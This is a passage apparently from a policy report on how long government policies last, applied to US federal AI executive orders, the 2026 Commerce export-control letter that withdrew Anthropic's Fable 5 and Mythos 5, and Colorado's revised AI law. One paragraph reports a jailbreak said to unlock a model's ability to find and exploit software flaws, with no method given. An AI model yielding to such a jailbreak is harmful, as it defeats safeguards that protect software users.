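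Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, points out that this method favors durable agencies. Kaufman never counted an agency created in 1935 and abolished in 1950, for example, because it existed in neither of the years he compared. Lewis used the government's manual to list agencies created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory bodies and a few other types. Of these 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. That is 59 percent, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* reported, although Lewis's article gives 62 percent.

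Lewis counted an agency as ended if the government abolished it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. A new name alone did not count. Successors therefore took over work from many of the 251 ended agencies. For example, Congress eliminated the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 and gave its remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. So the 59 percent figure overstates how often the government stopped an activity.

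### Hazard rates

The 59 percent figure also depends on when Lewis stopped counting, because an agency created in 1946 had fifty more years in which it could be ended than one created in 1996. Researchers account for this by estimating a hazard rate, which is the chance that something ends in a given year if it has lasted until then.

Lewis's agencies existed for a combined 6,550 years and had 251 endings, an average rate of ending of 3.8 percent a year. If every agency faced that rate every year, each would have a 68 percent chance (0.962¹⁰) of lasting ten years and a 31 percent chance of lasting thirty. The same calculation for Kaufman's result gives about 0.3 percent a year, less than a tenth of Lewis's rate.

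Hazard rates can change with age. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) argues that an agency's hazard rate need not be highest at the start, because ending an agency is costly and hard to reverse, so politicians have reason to wait and see how it performs. This disputes the older view that agencies become safer the longer they survive because they gather resources and allies.

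An average risk of termination that falls with age doesn't prove that age protects anything. Suppose half of all new agencies face a constant 10 percent risk each year and the other half face a constant 1 percent. The average risk among surviving agencies starts at 5.5 percent and drops to about 2 percent after twenty years, only because most of the vulnerable agencies have gone by then.

### When the other party takes over

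Lewis also estimated what raises an agency's hazard of termination. The hazard was about 67 percent higher when the president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. It was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the White House as when control was divided. It was highest for agencies created under one party's unified government that later faced a unified government of the other party. By Lewis's figures, that combination more than tripled the hazard.

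The veto player model predicts this pattern, because under divided government an agency's defenders are more likely to control one of the bodies whose consent its opponents need. Lewis also found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action, whereas Kaufman had seen no difference. Abolishing a statutory agency takes an act of Congress, and Lewis adds that such agencies are also better at winning supporters on congressional committees. His estimate can't separate the effects of these two advantages.

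Not every ending was an act of hostility. The hazard more than doubled in wartime, when presidents reorganized the government to fight.

*The Politics of Agency Death* applies similar methods to British executive agencies from 1989 to 2012. It finds that ministers, who face few veto points in Britain, tended to end agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially agencies that attracted heavy media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to be ended than those that met them.

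### Programs and major laws

An agency can disappear while its programs continue under another name, so Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied the programs themselves, following all 2,059 federal programs established between 1971 and 2003. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that programs were often cut, altered or eliminated, and more often when control of Congress passed from one party to the other. Program terminations rose sharply in Reagan's first year, for example. In their 2010 article, Berry, Burden and Howell attribute the risk to differences between the Congress that enacted a program and the one now in office, because a program loses protection as the members who voted for it leave.

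Pierson looked at the same Reagan years and found very little structural change. The two results are compatible because Pierson examined the largest social programs, while a count of 2,059 gives a small grant the same weight as a national benefit. Many programs can end without much effect on the welfare state as a whole.

No government publication lists repeals, so *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (Ragusa and Birkhead, 2015) uses old newspapers and reference works to identify major ones from 1877 to 2012. Repeals came in bursts, and were most likely when the majority party was ideologically united and had recently won power after a long time in the minority, like the Republicans who took both chambers in 1995. In the paper's statistical model, a one-standard-deviation rise in party unity increases the probability of repeal by 208 percent for that Congress, but makes no difference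 for a party that had controlled both chambers for the previous decade.

Ragusa and Birkhead also found some support for Krehbiel's spatial model. Repeal was less likely when the House and Senate were further apart, and more likely when Congress had moved left or right since it passed the law. But party unity and time in the minority had larger effects, and the model gives parties no separate role. Congress also repealed tax laws unusually often, and many wartime laws soon after the war ended.

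The repeal campaigns that attract the most attention have mostly failed. *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) identifies three major domestic campaigns since 1900, partly from spikes in *New York Times* articles that mention both "Congress" and "repeal." Only the campaign against Prohibition fully succeeded, even though Prohibition was in the Constitution and repealing it took more approvals than either of the other two campaigns needed. Opponents of the Affordable Care Act failed to repeal it in 2017. Democrats called for repeal of all or part of the Taft–Hartley Act, a 1947 labor law, in nine party platforms between 1948 and 1980, but its disputed clause on union membership is still in force.

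### Executive orders

Presidents had never revoked about three-quarters of the nearly 6,500 executive orders in a dataset covering 1937 to January 2021, although orders ought to be the least durable instrument because a president can revoke an earlier one alone. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) built the dataset by extending the one from *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower, 2017), which tested what determines how long orders last and ended in 2013.

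Excluding ceremonial orders, an executive order had an 11 percent chance of being revoked during the next presidential term. The chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the successor came from the other party. Orders issued under unified government were about 3 percentage points more likely to be revoked than others. Thrower had expected this, on the theory that presidents who face a hostile Congress write more moderate orders, which gives their successors less reason to revoke them.

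These figures don't measure how long an order had any effect, since many orders that were never revoked served their purpose long ago. In 1986 Reagan revoked at once more than 360 orders that the White House described as obsolete or inactive. Those orders account for almost a quarter of the revocations in Thrower's data.

Lowande and Poznansky focused on orders whose results a successor can't easily undo, such as selling land or releasing secret documents. Presidents revoked 21 percent of these orders and 30 percent of the rest. In 2015, for example, Obama recalled certain military equipment from local police forces, including tracked armored vehicles and grenade launchers. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but by then the Defense Department had scrapped most of the returned equipment.

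Such orders made up more than half of the total until the early 1950s but have made up only about a fifth since the Reagan administration. Most modern orders set rules or start policy processes inside the executive branch, and revoking them is usually enough to stop them. An order requiring AI developers to report their safety tests is one of these, because developers stop reporting when they are no longer required to.

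Presidents have also become more active since the data end. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews 2026) reports that Trump issued 225 executive orders in 2025, compared with yearly averages of 46 under Clinton and 38 under George W. Bush. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, and Obama revoked nine of Bush's. On the first day of his second term, Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the 2023 order on AI. The total of 78 comes from a student magazine at Bowdoin College. An 11 percent chance of revocation is therefore probably too low for an order issued today.

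### The selection problem

Statutory agencies outlast those that presidents create alone, but a selection problem makes it hard to tell whether requiring more approvals makes a policy last. A proposal that survives many veto points usually has broad support to begin with. Those supporters are often still in place when somebody proposes repeal, and they might defeat it even if a simple majority were enough to pass it.

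Social Security, for example, had both strong formal protection and overwhelming support, so its survival alone can't show which one mattered more.

Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* tracks 7,966 international agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012. It finds that treaties lasted longer than comparable executive agreements. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, while a congressional-executive agreement needs a simple majority in each chamber.

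Nyarko attributes the greater durability of treaties to the political effort of obtaining the Senate's consent. A president has little reason to make that effort for a promise he doesn't expect to keep, so using a treaty signals to the other country that he is committed. Treaties probably don't last longer because they are harder to leave, since presidents have claimed the power to withdraw from them on their own. Requiring the Senate's consent therefore seems to select durable agreements without doing much to stop presidents from ending them.

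A policy can start with broad support and still not last. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan 2008) examined how soon Congress amended significant laws. Laws written by politically diverse coalitions, such as those formed under divided government, were amended sooner than laws written by strong, unified ones. Maltzman and Shipan argue that a unified coalition can protect what it wants from later change.

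Executive orders show the opposite pattern, as those issued under unified government are ended more often. One possible reason for the difference is that Maltzman and Shipan count amendments that strengthen a law as well as those that weaken it. A compromise between hostile parties may leave issues unsettled that both want to revisit. Congress also amends laws that nobody is trying to repeal, so frequent amendment is weak evidence that a law is likely to be repealed.

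### Comparing close votes

Statistical controls can account for which party held power when a policy passed, but are much worse at capturing how strongly its supporters cared. Comparing proposals that barely passed with ones that barely failed largely avoids this problem. A ballot measure with 50.5 percent of the vote has almost the same support as one with 49.5 percent, but only the first becomes law.

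The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 state policies put to referendums since 1900, all of which came within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, and compared those that passed with those that failed. According to Stanford IRiSS's *Zach Freitas-Groff*, the policies that passed were 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later. At 100 years, just under 80 percent of them were in force, while just under 40 percent of the policies that failed had become law by some later route and were in force.

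Whether a defeated proposal later passes depends on whether its supporters try again. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz use the same method to study whether land conservation advocates ask voters again after narrowly losing a local referendum.

Since the narrow winners and losers began with nearly equal support, selection can't explain a 40-point gap. Passing a policy must itself make it more likely to be in place decades later. But this doesn't show that veto points are the reason, because an enacted policy has other advantages too. Freitas-Groff thinks the main one is that interest in an issue peaks around the vote and then fades, so few people try to change the result. He found little sign that policies win over voters or build their own support, which is hard to reconcile with Pierson's account of social programs. Policies also persisted at similar rates in states where it was easy to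 put a measure on the ballot and states where it was hard.

If he is right, a policy's best protection may be that nobody puts its repeal on the agenda. This fits the importance of committee scheduling in Congress. Freitas-Groff found similar persistence in congressional legislation, although failed proposals there often passed later in a weaker form.

To isolate the effect of the approvals themselves, researchers need policies with similar support that differ only in how hard they are to undo. The Congressional Review Act comes close to providing them. It lets a new Congress overturn, without a filibuster, rules that agencies completed in the last months of the previous Congress. Slightly older rules don't face this procedure, so comparing rules completed just before and just after the cutoff could show how much the 60-vote requirement protects a rule. The comparison would be imperfect because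 agencies know roughly when the cutoff will fall and hurry to finish the rules they care about most before it.

The Affordable Care Act's rules for insurers, which take 60 Senate votes to repeal, have outlasted its mandate penalty, which took only a simple majority to eliminate. The same coalition wanted both, so differences between coalitions can't explain why the rules lasted longer. But the penalty was far less popular than the rule against refusing sick customers, and it might have been eliminated first under any voting rule.

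### Rough rates, and how far they apply to AI rules

| Policy | Sample | Share that ended | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies created 1946–1997 | 426 | 59% by the end of 1997 | 3.8% |
| Executive orders, 1937 to January 2021 | Nearly 6,500 | About 25% revoked by 2021; 11% of non-ceremonial orders in the next presidential term | 3% during that term |
| State ballot measures that passed narrowly | Part of a sample of more than 800 close votes since 1900 | Just over 20% after 100 years | 0.2% |

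The table has no row for major federal statutes, because their risk of repeal varies so much from one Congress to the next that an average would mean little. The table also doesn't show that executive orders are safer than agencies, because Lewis counted many reorganized agencies as ended, while an order stays on the list until a president revokes it, even if it has had no effect for fifty years.

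State AI laws most resemble the policies in the last row, but they will almost certainly be ended at a higher rate than 0.2 percent a year. The state policies that Freitas-Groff studied usually dropped out of public debate after the vote, whereas interest in AI is growing. He found that policies were less likely to persist where interest in the issue could be expected to grow. Companies that dislike a state's AI law can also ask Congress to preempt it, and preemption would end the law's effect without a vote in that state.

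The party of the next president is a better predictor of whether a federal executive order on AI will be revoked than the long-run average. Adding Lowande and Poznansky's 4.5 points for a hostile successor to the 11 percent baseline gives a roughly 15 percent chance of revocation in the following term, and the revocations of 2025 suggest the true figure is now higher. None of these rates accounts for weak enforcement, so a state AI law would still count as in force if the state stopped funding the office that enforces it.

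## Federal AI rules made by the executive branch alone, 2023 to 2026

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the first broad federal policy on advanced AI, on October 30, 2023. Donald Trump campaigned on repealing it and did so on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. Creating and ending the policy each required only the president's approval. Yet parts of the policy outlived the order, and the Trump administration has since intervened in the release of AI models more forcefully than Biden did, also without Congress.

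### What Biden's order created

Most of the order instructed federal agencies. Only two main parts regulated AI and cloud companies, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

The more important part required developers to report to the Commerce Department. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defense. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to describe the training, the results of its safety tests and how it protected the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The other part directed Commerce to write a rule requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

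Commerce began collecting information from developers in early 2024. That September the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, proposed a permanent rule that would require quarterly reports. The comment period closed in October, and Biden left office before the bureau had finished either this rule or the cloud rule.

Commerce also set up the AI Safety Institute, announced two days after Biden signed the order. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, and was meant to test advanced models and write guidelines. In 2024 two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements didn't cover every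 frontier developer or require anyone to publish the test results.

Finally, in March 2024 the White House budget office issued guidance on federal agencies' own use of AI. It required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer, list its uses of AI, and take precautions with any use that could affect people's safety or rights.

| Part of the 2023 policy | Support apart from the order | What happened after revocation |
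|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers | A 1950 law that allows such demands but doesn't require them | Ended |
| Permanent reporting rule | None, since it was only a proposal | Never finished |
| AI Safety Institute | NIST's general powers and voluntary agreements with companies | Renamed in June 2025, with a narrower mission |
| Guidance to agencies | Statutes passed in 2020 and 2022 | Replaced in April 2025, with much of it kept |

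### Why some parts outlived the order

Revoking the order did not automatically cancel what agencies had already done under it. Three days later, in another order, Trump ordered officials to review those actions and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his policy. Officials therefore decided on each part of the old policy separately.

Developer reporting ended because only the president's order had required it. The guidance to agencies also had a basis in law. In 2020 Congress had told the budget office to issue guidance on federal use of AI and keep it updated, and in 2022 it had told agencies to list their AI uses. The new administration could rewrite the guidance but could not legally drop it.

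These statutes protected the existence of the guidance more than its content. The April 2025 version put more emphasis on adopting AI quickly, but it kept the chief AI officers and required testing and human oversight for uses it classed as "high-impact." No statute required most agencies to have a chief AI officer, but the administration evidently found the post useful, as might any government that wanted its agencies to use more AI.

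No statute established the AI Safety Institute, so the Commerce Department could have closed it. But in June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It told the center to focus on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to defend American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. The institute counts as having survived under the method Lewis used to count terminated agencies, because it stayed in the same place and kept testing models.

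The center's purpose changed more than its work did. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The following month the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, named the center when a member of Congress asked who in Commerce assesses the risks of AI models. This is conversion, the use of an existing body for a new purpose. The administration disliked the policy that had created the center, but it valued a team that knew how to test frontier models.

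Neither surviving part forced AI developers to do anything. The guidance applied to federal agencies, and the companies had volunteered for the tests, so industry had little reason to ask the new president to abolish either one.

### Why a final rule is harder to undo

If BIS had finished the reporting rule, revoking Biden's order would not by itself have removed it. An agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, and respond to the important ones when it issues the final rule. Repeal normally requires the same steps, which can take a year or more. People harmed by the repeal can then sue, and a court will examine the agency's reasons.

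The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1983. In 1977 the Transportation Department had required new cars to have either airbags or seat belts that fastened automatically. The Reagan administration rescinded the rule in 1981. Carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of their cars, and the department argued that the rule might save few lives because owners would detach the belts.

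The justices agreed unanimously that this was not a good enough reason to abandon the whole rule. The department could have required airbags if automatic belts didn't work, but it had not considered doing so. The Court held that an agency rescinding a rule must look at the relevant evidence and explain how it supports the decision, so winning an election was not enough to justify the change.

In 1984 Reagan's appointees at the department, who had set out to remove the rule, issued a new version of it. The new version phased in the requirement, but the department promised to drop it if states with two-thirds of the population made people wear seat belts. Too few states passed laws that qualified, so by the 1990 model year every new car had to have airbags or automatic belts.

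Later decisions made the test easier to pass in some respects. In 2009 the Court explained that an agency doesn't have to prove its new policy is better than the old one. But the agency must explain itself more fully if it contradicts its own earlier findings or if people have come to rely on the old policy. In 2020 the Court used this reasoning to stop the first Trump administration from ending DACA, a program that shielded from deportation about 700,000 immigrants who had arrived as children. Although the Obama administration had created DACA by memorandum, without notice and comment, the Court faulted the Department of Homeland Security for ending it without considering how much its recipients relied on it.

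A court that applies this test is an unusual veto player because it doesn't need a preferred policy. In principle, it will accept any policy that the agency has the power to adopt and can justify. Such review therefore tends to delay repeal rather than prevent it, although a delay that lasts until the next election may have the same effect as prevention.

The test applies only to agencies, and the Supreme Court does not treat the president as an agency under the relevant statute. Trump therefore didn't have to gather evidence, invite comments or answer objections before revoking Biden's order. The reporting rule was only a proposal and had no legal force, so no one had to justify dropping it either.

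The rule probably would not have lasted long even if Commerce had finished it. In 2025 Congress could use the Congressional Review Act's fast-track procedure to overturn rules completed since about August 2024, and BIS didn't publish its proposal until that September. To avoid this, Commerce would have had to propose and complete the rule within about nine months of Biden's order. The new administration could still have chosen not to enforce it.

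### The chip export rule

In its last week, the Biden administration issued a much more ambitious rule that divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy practically none. Most other countries faced a cap on how many they could import, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies. The rule also put the weights of the most capable closed models under export control for the first time.

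Commerce took comments only after issuing the rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allowed this by exempting most export rules from the ordinary notice-and-comment requirements. It also exempts them from the usual form of judicial review. Congress wanted the government to be able to act quickly when a foreign military might obtain dangerous technology. The exemptions also make export rules quick to remove. A chip company that relied on the rule couldn't bring an ordinary *State Farm* case against its repeal.

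Most companies were due to comply from May 15, 2025. On May 13, when the policy was four months old, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation," according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Commerce told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime.

Lawyers still describe the rule's status differently. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of non-enforcement. The distinction made no practical difference to chip exporters in 2025, but it could matter later. If the rule was never rescinded, a future administration could begin enforcing it without writing a new one.

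### The voluntary order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The White House then drafted an order asking developers to let the government examine such models before release. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but rejected it a few hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A source quoted by Lawfare said Trump "just hates regulation."

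Opponents of the draft had feared that a voluntary review would turn into a license requirement. Twelve days later, Trump signed a version that cut the government's pre-release access from 90 days to 30, according to another Lawfare article. Trump was the only formal veto player throughout, but an adviser without a vote had delayed the order and may have helped to weaken it.

The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is Executive Order 14409. It works in these steps:

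1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other "trusted partners."
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

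A separate clause provides that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory license or permit for new models. Another, common in executive orders, prevents anyone from suing to enforce the order.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days run only until the developer shares the model with trusted partners, though press reports often described them as a review before public release. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long such partners can have the model before the public gets it. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order also left "covered frontier model" undefined and provided no new money, and warned that the review would have gaps if major developers stayed out.

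OpenAI and Anthropic both praised the order, whose purely voluntary process offered them some influence over terms still unwritten. The president could not have gone much further on his own authority, because a mandatory license requires a statute and the order cited none. Ten days later, the Commerce Department decided that an existing statute already allowed it to require licenses.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

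On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or a related model, Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released to the public. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it disabled both models for everybody because it could not separate foreign from American users at short notice.

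Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which BIS can send to tell a company privately that it needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to firms selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's article on the directive said the instrument was not new but called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

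Very few people had to agree to the letter to Anthropic. An ordinary application for an export license goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told a House committee in July that the letter had not been through any such review and hadn't needed one. The formal decision belonged to the Commerce Department, and Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter.

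The government was apparently concerned about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. According to Mayer Brown, the letter followed an American company's warning that researchers had found a jailbreak that unlocked Fable's ability to discover and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. It had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor flaws that were already known, and it said other public models could find them without any jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

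Kessler said Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risks. But the letter gave Anthropic no details, so outsiders have no good way to judge whether the danger justified withdrawing a product with hundreds of millions of users. In *State Farm*, by contrast, the government had to put its reasons on the record and defend them.

### Whether the letter was legal

Commerce cited two provisions. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' capabilities provided a factual basis for concern about those services, but it found no precedent for restricting every foreign person on those grounds, whatever their country or purpose.

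It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving foreigners remote access to software was not an export if they received no underlying technology or source code. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

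The Harvard Law Review essay compares an AI model with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code that it can run. Giving source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export, but giving them object code does not, even though an expert can sometimes work backward from the object code to the source code. Someone who types a question into Fable learns much less about its design than someone who has a program's object code learns about that program.

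Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this. The danger is real, but if access counted as an export just because it makes copying possible, the exemption for object code would be hard to explain.

The chip rule of January 2025 would have given the Commerce Department a more regular way to control model weights. The administration abandoned the rule, so it had a weaker legal basis when it later wanted to restrict a model. The rule would not have settled the main dispute, however, because it did not cover remote use.

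An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Because the 2018 act bars most ordinary challenges to export decisions, the customer argued that the directive exceeded what the statute allows. That claim is harder to win than one that an agency failed to explain its decision. Commerce lifted the restriction a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. If so, Commerce could still rely on the same legal theory in another letter.

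### How the models came back

Commerce eased the restrictions in two stages. On June 26 it allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, as well as foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. On June 30 Lutnick wrote that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 no longer needed a license, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic began restoring access on July 1.

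Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse and to cooperate more widely with the government, MeriTalk reported. In a post quoted by Bove (2026), Lutnick described two weeks of work to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. The controls lasted 18 days. Neither Congress nor a court helped impose or lift them, and the government obtained changes from Anthropic that it could only have requested under the June order.

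At the same time, OpenAI was preparing to release its own new models, the GPT-5.6 series. On June 26 it announced that, at the government's request, it would first offer them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, reported that OpenAI also said it didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default." On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

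### Voluntary review or licensing

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that these events amount to a licensing system. The government sets the standards, influences who gets a model early and decides when the public can have it. No single step requires a license, but a company that has watched a competitor lose its two best models is unlikely to refuse a request. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with very different politics, reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

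This episode should be interpreted cautiously because the government restricted only one developer's models, and for less than three weeks. Anthropic had been in a separate dispute with the Defense Department since February, so the letter may have had as much to do with that company as with frontier models in general. OpenAI has its own reasons to cooperate with the government and has said it favors mandatory evaluations of advanced systems.

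Kessler's testimony is the strongest evidence for Conner's side. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the process in the June order. The order calls that process voluntary, but Kessler linked it to a threat he can carry out. Like the presidential veto, this power can have an effect without being used, so Commerce may now be able to influence model releases without sending more letters.

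Little more is known about the framework because the administration has kept its terms secret. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the administration finished it by the August 1 deadline but wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government released 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought revealed very little.

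Conner returned to the subject in October with *The Many Open Questions* (2026), a Lawfare article listing things the public still didn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November the White House declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

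### Quick to end and quick to impose

People who want strict AI rules tend to think executive orders are too easy to revoke. The events of 2026 should also worry people who want few rules. With so few veto points, policy follows what the current president wants, which may change within a single term. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped export controls on model weights, calling them a burden on innovation. Thirteen months later it used export controls to take two models away from the public. There had been no election, new statute or court ruling in between, although models had become much more capable.

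This limits what the long-run figures on executive orders can predict. The end of Biden's order fits Lowande and Poznansky's finding that the risk is higher under a president from the other party, but that finding would not have helped anyone foresee a president reversing his own policy on a matter that divided his advisers.

The present arrangement should be even easier to end than Biden's order was. It rests on an order that disclaims any power to compel, on unpublished terms, and on an implied threat. A new president could keep the order and stop asking for access. Since the terms are secret, the public might not notice for some time. Nobody could sue to keep the reviews going, and outsiders have little they could claim to have relied on.

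The process may still acquire defenders. The Just Security essay on the "chokepoint state" argues that the largest developers would benefit from a process they help to design, since the government would treat them as insiders while smaller companies struggled to qualify. If that is right, these developers might lobby to keep the system, much as groups that formed around pensions came to defend those programs. So far there is more evidence of the opposite. OpenAI objected publicly when it had to delay a launch, and Anthropic lost its best products for more than two weeks.

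Congress could limit what the president can do. Conner proposes a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with required disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. A president who wanted to keep his current freedom to act could veto such a bill, as George W. Bush vetoed the 2008 bill that would have banned waterboarding. The executive branch avoided veto points when it imposed the controls, and those same veto points would protect its power to impose them again.

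Commerce could also make its system more predictable without a new law. Mayer Brown suggests the department could list the kinds of model it is worried about in a temporary export category, so that every developer would know where the threshold was. This would not add a veto point, because the department could change the list at any time. But it would have to make changes publicly and for all companies at once, which it can avoid by using private letters.

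In its June 12 statement, Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but asked for a statutory process with clear rules, based on technical facts. Companies usually lobby against new laws that restrict their products. A company that has suddenly lost a product may prefer even a fairly strict law, because a single department could not change it.

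## Two broad AI laws changed before they fully applied: Colorado and the European Union

In 2024 Colorado and the European Union each passed a broad AI law and gave companies roughly two years to prepare for its main duties. Both changed their laws in 2026, shortly before those duties were due to begin. Colorado's legislators spent two years looking for a replacement they could agree on, while the EU finished about seven months after the European Commission (its executive) proposed the changes. One would expect the reverse from the number of veto points. Colorado needed the agreement of its two legislative chambers and its governor, and Democrats controlled all three. The EU needed a proposal from the Commission, a majority in a parliament with eight political groups, and the support of at least 15 of 27 national governments.

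### Colorado's 2024 act and the lawsuit

Colorado's act, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, schooling, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026) describes the act as the first comprehensive US statute on algorithmic discrimination. Such discrimination occurs when an AI system unlawfully disadvantages people because of a trait such as race or sex, and the act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent it. Employers would have had to set up risk management programs, assess the impact of their systems and review them every year, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026).

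Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024, but he and other state officials soon wanted to revisit it because they feared it would harm innovation and competition, CFO Dive reported. Legislators could not agree on new terms in 2025. In a special session that August, they delayed the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, without changing the act's duties.

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act. It argued that an AI model is constitutionally protected expression and that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was too vague to enforce. The US Justice Department joined the case on April 24, the first time the federal government had joined a suit against a state AI law, according to PPC Land (2026). The department argued in *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* that the act violated the constitutional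 guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the act would require companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

Three days later, before the legislature voted on a replacement, a single federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Attorney General Phil Weiser also said he would not enforce the act that summer.

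The replacement, SB 26-189, went from introduction to signature in 13 days. Senators introduced it on May 1 and passed it 34 to 1 on May 7 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The House passed an amended version 57 to 6 two days later, the Senate accepted the changes on May 12, and Polis signed the bill on May 14. The 2024 act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new one takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's suit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

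### What Colorado dropped and kept

| Part of the 2024 act | In the 2026 act |
|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Dropped |
| Risk management programs | Dropped |
| Annual impact assessments | Dropped |
| Technical documentation from developers to the companies that use their systems | Kept |
| Notice to consumers, and an explanation after an unfavorable decision | Kept; the explanation is due within 30 days |
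| Correction of wrong personal data, and review by a person | Kept |
| Enforcement by the attorney general, with no new right for individuals to sue | Kept; until 2030 companies get 60 days to fix a violation where that is possible |

The new act regulates "automated decision-making technology" instead of "high-risk" systems. It defines the term as technology that processes personal data to produce outputs such as scores, rankings and recommendations. The duties apply when this technology materially influences a decision about matters such as someone's job, home, loan or insurance.

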